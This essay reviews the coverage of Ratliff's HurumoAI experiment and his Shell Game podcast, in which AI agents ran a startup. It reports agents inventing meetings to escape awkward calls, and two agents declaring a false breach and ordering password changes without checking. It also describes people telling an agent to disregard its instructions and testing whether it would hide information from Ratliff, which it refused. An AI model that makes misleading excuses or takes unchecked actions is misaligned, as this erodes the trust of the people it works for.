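Journalists liked the essay and the podcast, and hardly any objected to how Ratliff had set up the experiment. They drew different conclusions from it. Tangermann cited it to dispute AI leaders' promises, while most other outlets invited Ratliff on air and used HurumoAI to explain what agents are. Marketplace credited the agents with a logo, a website and a product, and concluded that AI has "complicated benefits and limits". WIRED discussed the essay on its own podcast, *Uncanny Valley*, and pointed listeners to two more pessimistic articles, one about how badly agents do as freelancers and one about who is to blame when they make mistakes.

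Radiolab called the show "smart, funny, and truly bizarre". Its host, Simon Adler, ended the broadcast by defending work made by humans, according to Metacast's summary. Kendra Pierre-Louis, who interviewed Ratliff for Scientific American, was uneasy about the idea behind Sloth Surf because she often gets story ideas from incidental details that an AI summary would probably drop. For example, a sentence in Mark Kurlansky's *Cod* about Basque boats already fishing off Canada in the 1500s led her to read Canadian history. Ratliff agreed with her.

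The most hopeful response came from el Kaliouby, the investor who interviewed Ratliff for Masters of Scale. She also talked to Kyle for more than half an hour, until a timer cut him off. He told her that he was in an office with a lamp he had picked up in Argentina, and that he started every conversation afresh, although Ratliff had built the memory document to prevent that. El Kaliouby found him a little clunky but enjoyed the conversation, and she came away more certain that people and agents will normally work side by side. She funds companies that depend on this, which gives her a reason to believe it. Her view doesn't really contradict Tangermann's, because he was judging the agents of 2025 and she had later ones in mind.

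The awards recognition went to Ratliff's podcast, Shell Game, rather than to the essay. *2026 Ambies Nominees* (2026) lists it for best knowledge, science or tech podcast, alongside Radiolab. In September 2026 the Online News Association gave it the prize for AI reporting by a "micro newsroom", and four other AI projects won in the larger size classes (McGregor, 2026, *Congratulations to the Winners of the 2026 Online Journalism Awards*). Aspen Digital (2026), the association's partner for the category, says the prize was for reporting that describes AI technologies "clearly and accurately". This suggests that Ratliff is a reliable reporter, but it doesn't show whether agents can run companies.

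### Kyle's public

Kyle, Megan and Ash had put their email addresses on the company's website, and hundreds of people wrote to them once the podcast began. In Shell Game's *Kyle vs. the World* (2026), Ratliff plays some of the replies. People criticised Kyle's leadership, asked him for jobs and enquired about the company's environmental impact. When someone reminisced about an adventure with a shopping cart, Kyle replied that he still couldn't believe they hadn't been arrested. He promised to phone someone he mistook for his mother. He did better with people who told him to disregard his instructions, turning them down with "nice try".

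Mat Honan, the editor in chief of MIT Technology Review and an old friend of Ratliff's, tested the agents harder. He approached Kyle about a job, then suggested buying the company, and asked Kyle to promise to keep certain information from Ratliff. Kyle refused and told Ratliff. Honan also sent Megan a legal threat from a made-up firm called Costa Rica Sloth Surfing Experiences, Inc. Megan passed it to Kyle without answering. Kyle told her to delete nothing and said he would contact a lawyer straight away, though he never called.

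Much of this was sensible, and better than the agents' earlier habit of telling strangers whatever they asked. But both agents treated a sloth-surfing company's trademark claim as an emergency, making many calls and sending many emails, and neither seems to have suspected a joke.

Honan told Kyle he had written a short item about the podcast for his magazine. Kyle asked whether it would address the "is this real or is this a bit" confusion. Honan said he had played it straight and written mainly about Ratliff.

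### Objections to the experiment

Kyle's question about HurumoAI is reasonable, but few people have pressed it in print. Detailed criticism is hard to find, and none of it seems to come from AI researchers or companies that build agents. Most coverage consists of friendly interviews. For example, Charley Johnson called Shell Game "thought-provoking" when he introduced *What Happens When Your Coworkers Are AI Agents*, his interview with Ratliff in the newsletter Untangled. The lack of criticism therefore shows little about how well the experiment would withstand it.

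Tangermann calls HurumoAI "fictional", which is misleading because the company released an app that people use. Ratliff did tell el Kaliouby that a big part of the show is making people laugh at a serious subject, and that for the sake of the story he rather hoped Kyle would mess up his interview with her. This doesn't mean that he staged anything. But he chose which incidents to broadcast, and failures are more entertaining than routine work, so they probably take up a larger share of the show than they did of the agents' work.

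Greenberg brought up the age of Ratliff's tools on Clearer Thinking in February 2026. He had been amazed by how much coding agents had improved in the previous three months. The day before, between other tasks and without ever looking at the code, he had used Claude Code to build a system that read each incoming email and guessed the sender's relationship to him. Ratliff said that his own system was "already maybe almost obsolete", but he didn't think newer models had made much difference to the agents as employees. A model that thinks for 20 minutes, for instance, is not much use in a conversation. His experience is limited evidence about newer models, because he had mostly been putting them into a system designed in 2025. A system built from scratch for them might have done better.

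The closest thing to an objection in principle came from Josh Tyson, who interviewed Ratliff for UX Magazine's *The Confabulation Machine*. Tyson has co-written a book that advises against treating AI agents as people because it causes many problems, but he liked that Ratliff had confronted the problem directly. Ratliff has said that he was copying what vendors do, and he ended up close to Tyson's position. He told el Kaliouby that a company with agents should call them something like "Bot one", because people can shrug off a bot's spreadsheet mistake but would hear "John lied about his spreadsheet" as an accusation against a colleague.

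### The LinkedIn ban

Giving an agent a human identity also caused Ratliff problems on LinkedIn. He had told the agents to create their own profiles, and they filled them in on their own. LinkedIn soon banned every agent except Kyle, who began posting about life as a startup founder. Ratliff told Scientific American that Kyle was an exceptional poster. One post opened by saying that hiring is easy but keeping people when the company changes direction is hard. Another opened by saying that hiring is hard. The posts contradicted each other, but both sounded just like a startup influencer. Kyle gained more than 300 connections, and Ratliff thinks most, but not all, of them knew he was an AI.

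LinkedIn's marketing department had heard Shell Game and invited Ratliff to talk about agents. The staff said they were big fans of Kyle and invited him too. The two gave a talk by video to more than 500 LinkedIn employees, by Ratliff's count. LinkedIn banned Kyle the next day. This was probably in early 2026, since Shell Game described him as a regular poster on 11 February and TechStuff's *LinkedIn Loved This AI Agent. And Then They Banned It* (2026) came out on 22 April.

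LinkedIn argued, as Ratliff reports it, that Kyle's posts were "inauthentic engagement". TechStuff says more simply that Kyle isn't a person. The rule dates back to at least 2022, when a LinkedIn spokesperson told Michigan Public (2022) that every profile "must represent a real person", after Stanford researchers had alerted the company to suspicious profiles.

Ratliff replied that LinkedIn wasn't authentic to begin with and that, speaking loosely, half the people on it were already writing their posts with AI. He conceded that someone who loves LinkedIn might feel about Kyle's posts the way he himself feels about AI-written journalism, and that this person would have a point.

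His main reply doesn't really address the rule, which is about who holds an account, not how they write. A person who posts AI-written text under their own name can still be held accountable for it. The invitation does make LinkedIn look inconsistent, but the marketing staff who liked Kyle may not have been involved in enforcing the rules.

Ratliff's claims about the amount of automated writing were better supported. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*, reported in July that LinkedIn had blocked billions of attempts to post automated comments within a few months. By late August more than a million people had clicked the new button, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*, so plenty of LinkedIn's users do mind AI slop. Ratliff has since made it the subject of Shell Game's third season, a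 three-episode miniseries listed by Podnews.

### Ratliff on working with agents

Ratliff told Greenberg that he was "not really pro or anti" AI, just always sceptical. He finds the experts hard to trust because both the enthusiasts and the doubters have strong motives for what they believe. He doesn't use AI for his writing and barely uses it outside the show, though he lets software transcribe some of his tapes. He says this is because he likes doing things himself, not because of a moral position.

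Ratliff also suspects that agents often solve problems nobody had. His favourite example is booking a restaurant, which AI companies like to use in demonstrations. He said most Americans don't make restaurant reservations, and those who do can already use a website. Greenberg said he once set off a booking agent by accident, and it kept phoning a Thai restaurant because he couldn't work out how to turn it off for two days.

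Ratliff said in several interviews that running HurumoAI was lonely. It was easier than managing people in one respect, because agents have no personal lives or careers to worry about, but he didn't think this ease was healthy. He shouted at the agents, but he also sometimes felt proud of them. He could not decide whether to say "please" to them. Saying it means treating a program as a person, but someone who gives orders all day without it may become less pleasant to be around. These feelings are good evidence of how six months with agents affected one sceptical man who knew exactly how they worked. They may not be typical, since Julia, the only other human at the company, was quite comfortable with her AI colleagues.

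Ratliff blames much of this confusion on the companies that make the models. He argues that agents imitate people because of post-training, the stage at which developers shape how a finished language model behaves. Developers could shape it differently, and he thinks they chose imitation partly for commercial reasons. His experience with HurumoAI shows that imitation works, since the agents' names and voices affected him even though he had picked them himself, but it doesn't show why developers chose it.

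The experiment changed Ratliff's mind most about autonomy. One day he logged into Megan's email from his phone, which triggered a security alert. Megan contacted Kyle about it without being told to, which at first amazed Ratliff. Then the two agents decided there had been a breach and told everyone to change their passwords, where a human colleague would have asked whether anyone had just logged in.

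Ratliff now thinks agents should only provide skills to people who know the job. He knows lawyers who get much more done with ChatGPT, but a lawyer who files a brief it wrote may cite cases that don't exist. He expects "epic disasters" at companies that give agents too much freedom. His experience supports the advice better than the forecast, because the forecast depends on how careless large companies turn out to be.

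### Power, consciousness and catastrophe

Ratliff is not sure that a billion-dollar company with one worker would be much of an achievement. An AI ethicist had pointed out to him that a founder in the 1950s could be proud of employing thousands of people, whereas success now is just about making a fortune. Greenberg added that such a company would concentrate power more than one that pays a thousand employees. Ratliff agreed, but he worries more about the few companies that make the leading models, because everyone else has to use what they release. If only one or two of them win, he thinks they will determine everything that happens with the technology.

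By Ratliff's account, Bohacek is more optimistic. He thinks AI could also give power to people who lack it, for example by helping them organise politically, and that the outcome depends on how people govern the technology. HurumoAI is only a small example of what worries Ratliff. It rented its voices, models and agent platform from other companies, and its staff fell silent when the credits ran out. But we can't infer from that dependence on suppliers how many AI companies will survive or how governments will treat them.

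On consciousness, Greenberg brought up an Anthropic experiment that lets a model choose to end a conversation, partly in case such systems could one day suffer. Ratliff said it felt "a bit ridiculous" to worry much about this with current models, though he was glad Anthropic was doing the research. He then told a story that makes the question harder to dismiss, about deciding to replace Kyle as chief executive with Megan. He expected her to agree at once, as the agents usually did, but she said she didn't want to go behind Kyle's back and wasn't sure she was ready. She often got off the phone quickly, claiming to have another meeting. Other agents did the same when he asked why they were doing badly at their jobs.

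There were no other meetings. Ratliff suspects the models learned the behaviour from their training data, because people do make excuses to escape awkward conversations. That is plausible, especially as he had told the agents to play startup employees. But he admitted he couldn't see how to tell real discomfort from a performance of it, and his phone calls can't settle the question. He also said that if an AI ever became conscious, people like him wouldn't believe it.

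Ratliff's doubts about AI catastrophe long predate HurumoAI. In 2001 he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known person warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky told him that the singularity, when machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence and transform the world, was five years away. Ratliff admits that this has biased him, and that people who make such forecasts only have to be right once.

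The missed date is a good reason to be wary of Yudkowsky's dates, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because someone can be wrong about when a technology will arrive and still be right about what it will do. The muddles at HurumoAI are also weak evidence against the danger, because Ratliff built his agents from the commercial models of 2025 and early 2026, and the warnings are about far more capable systems.
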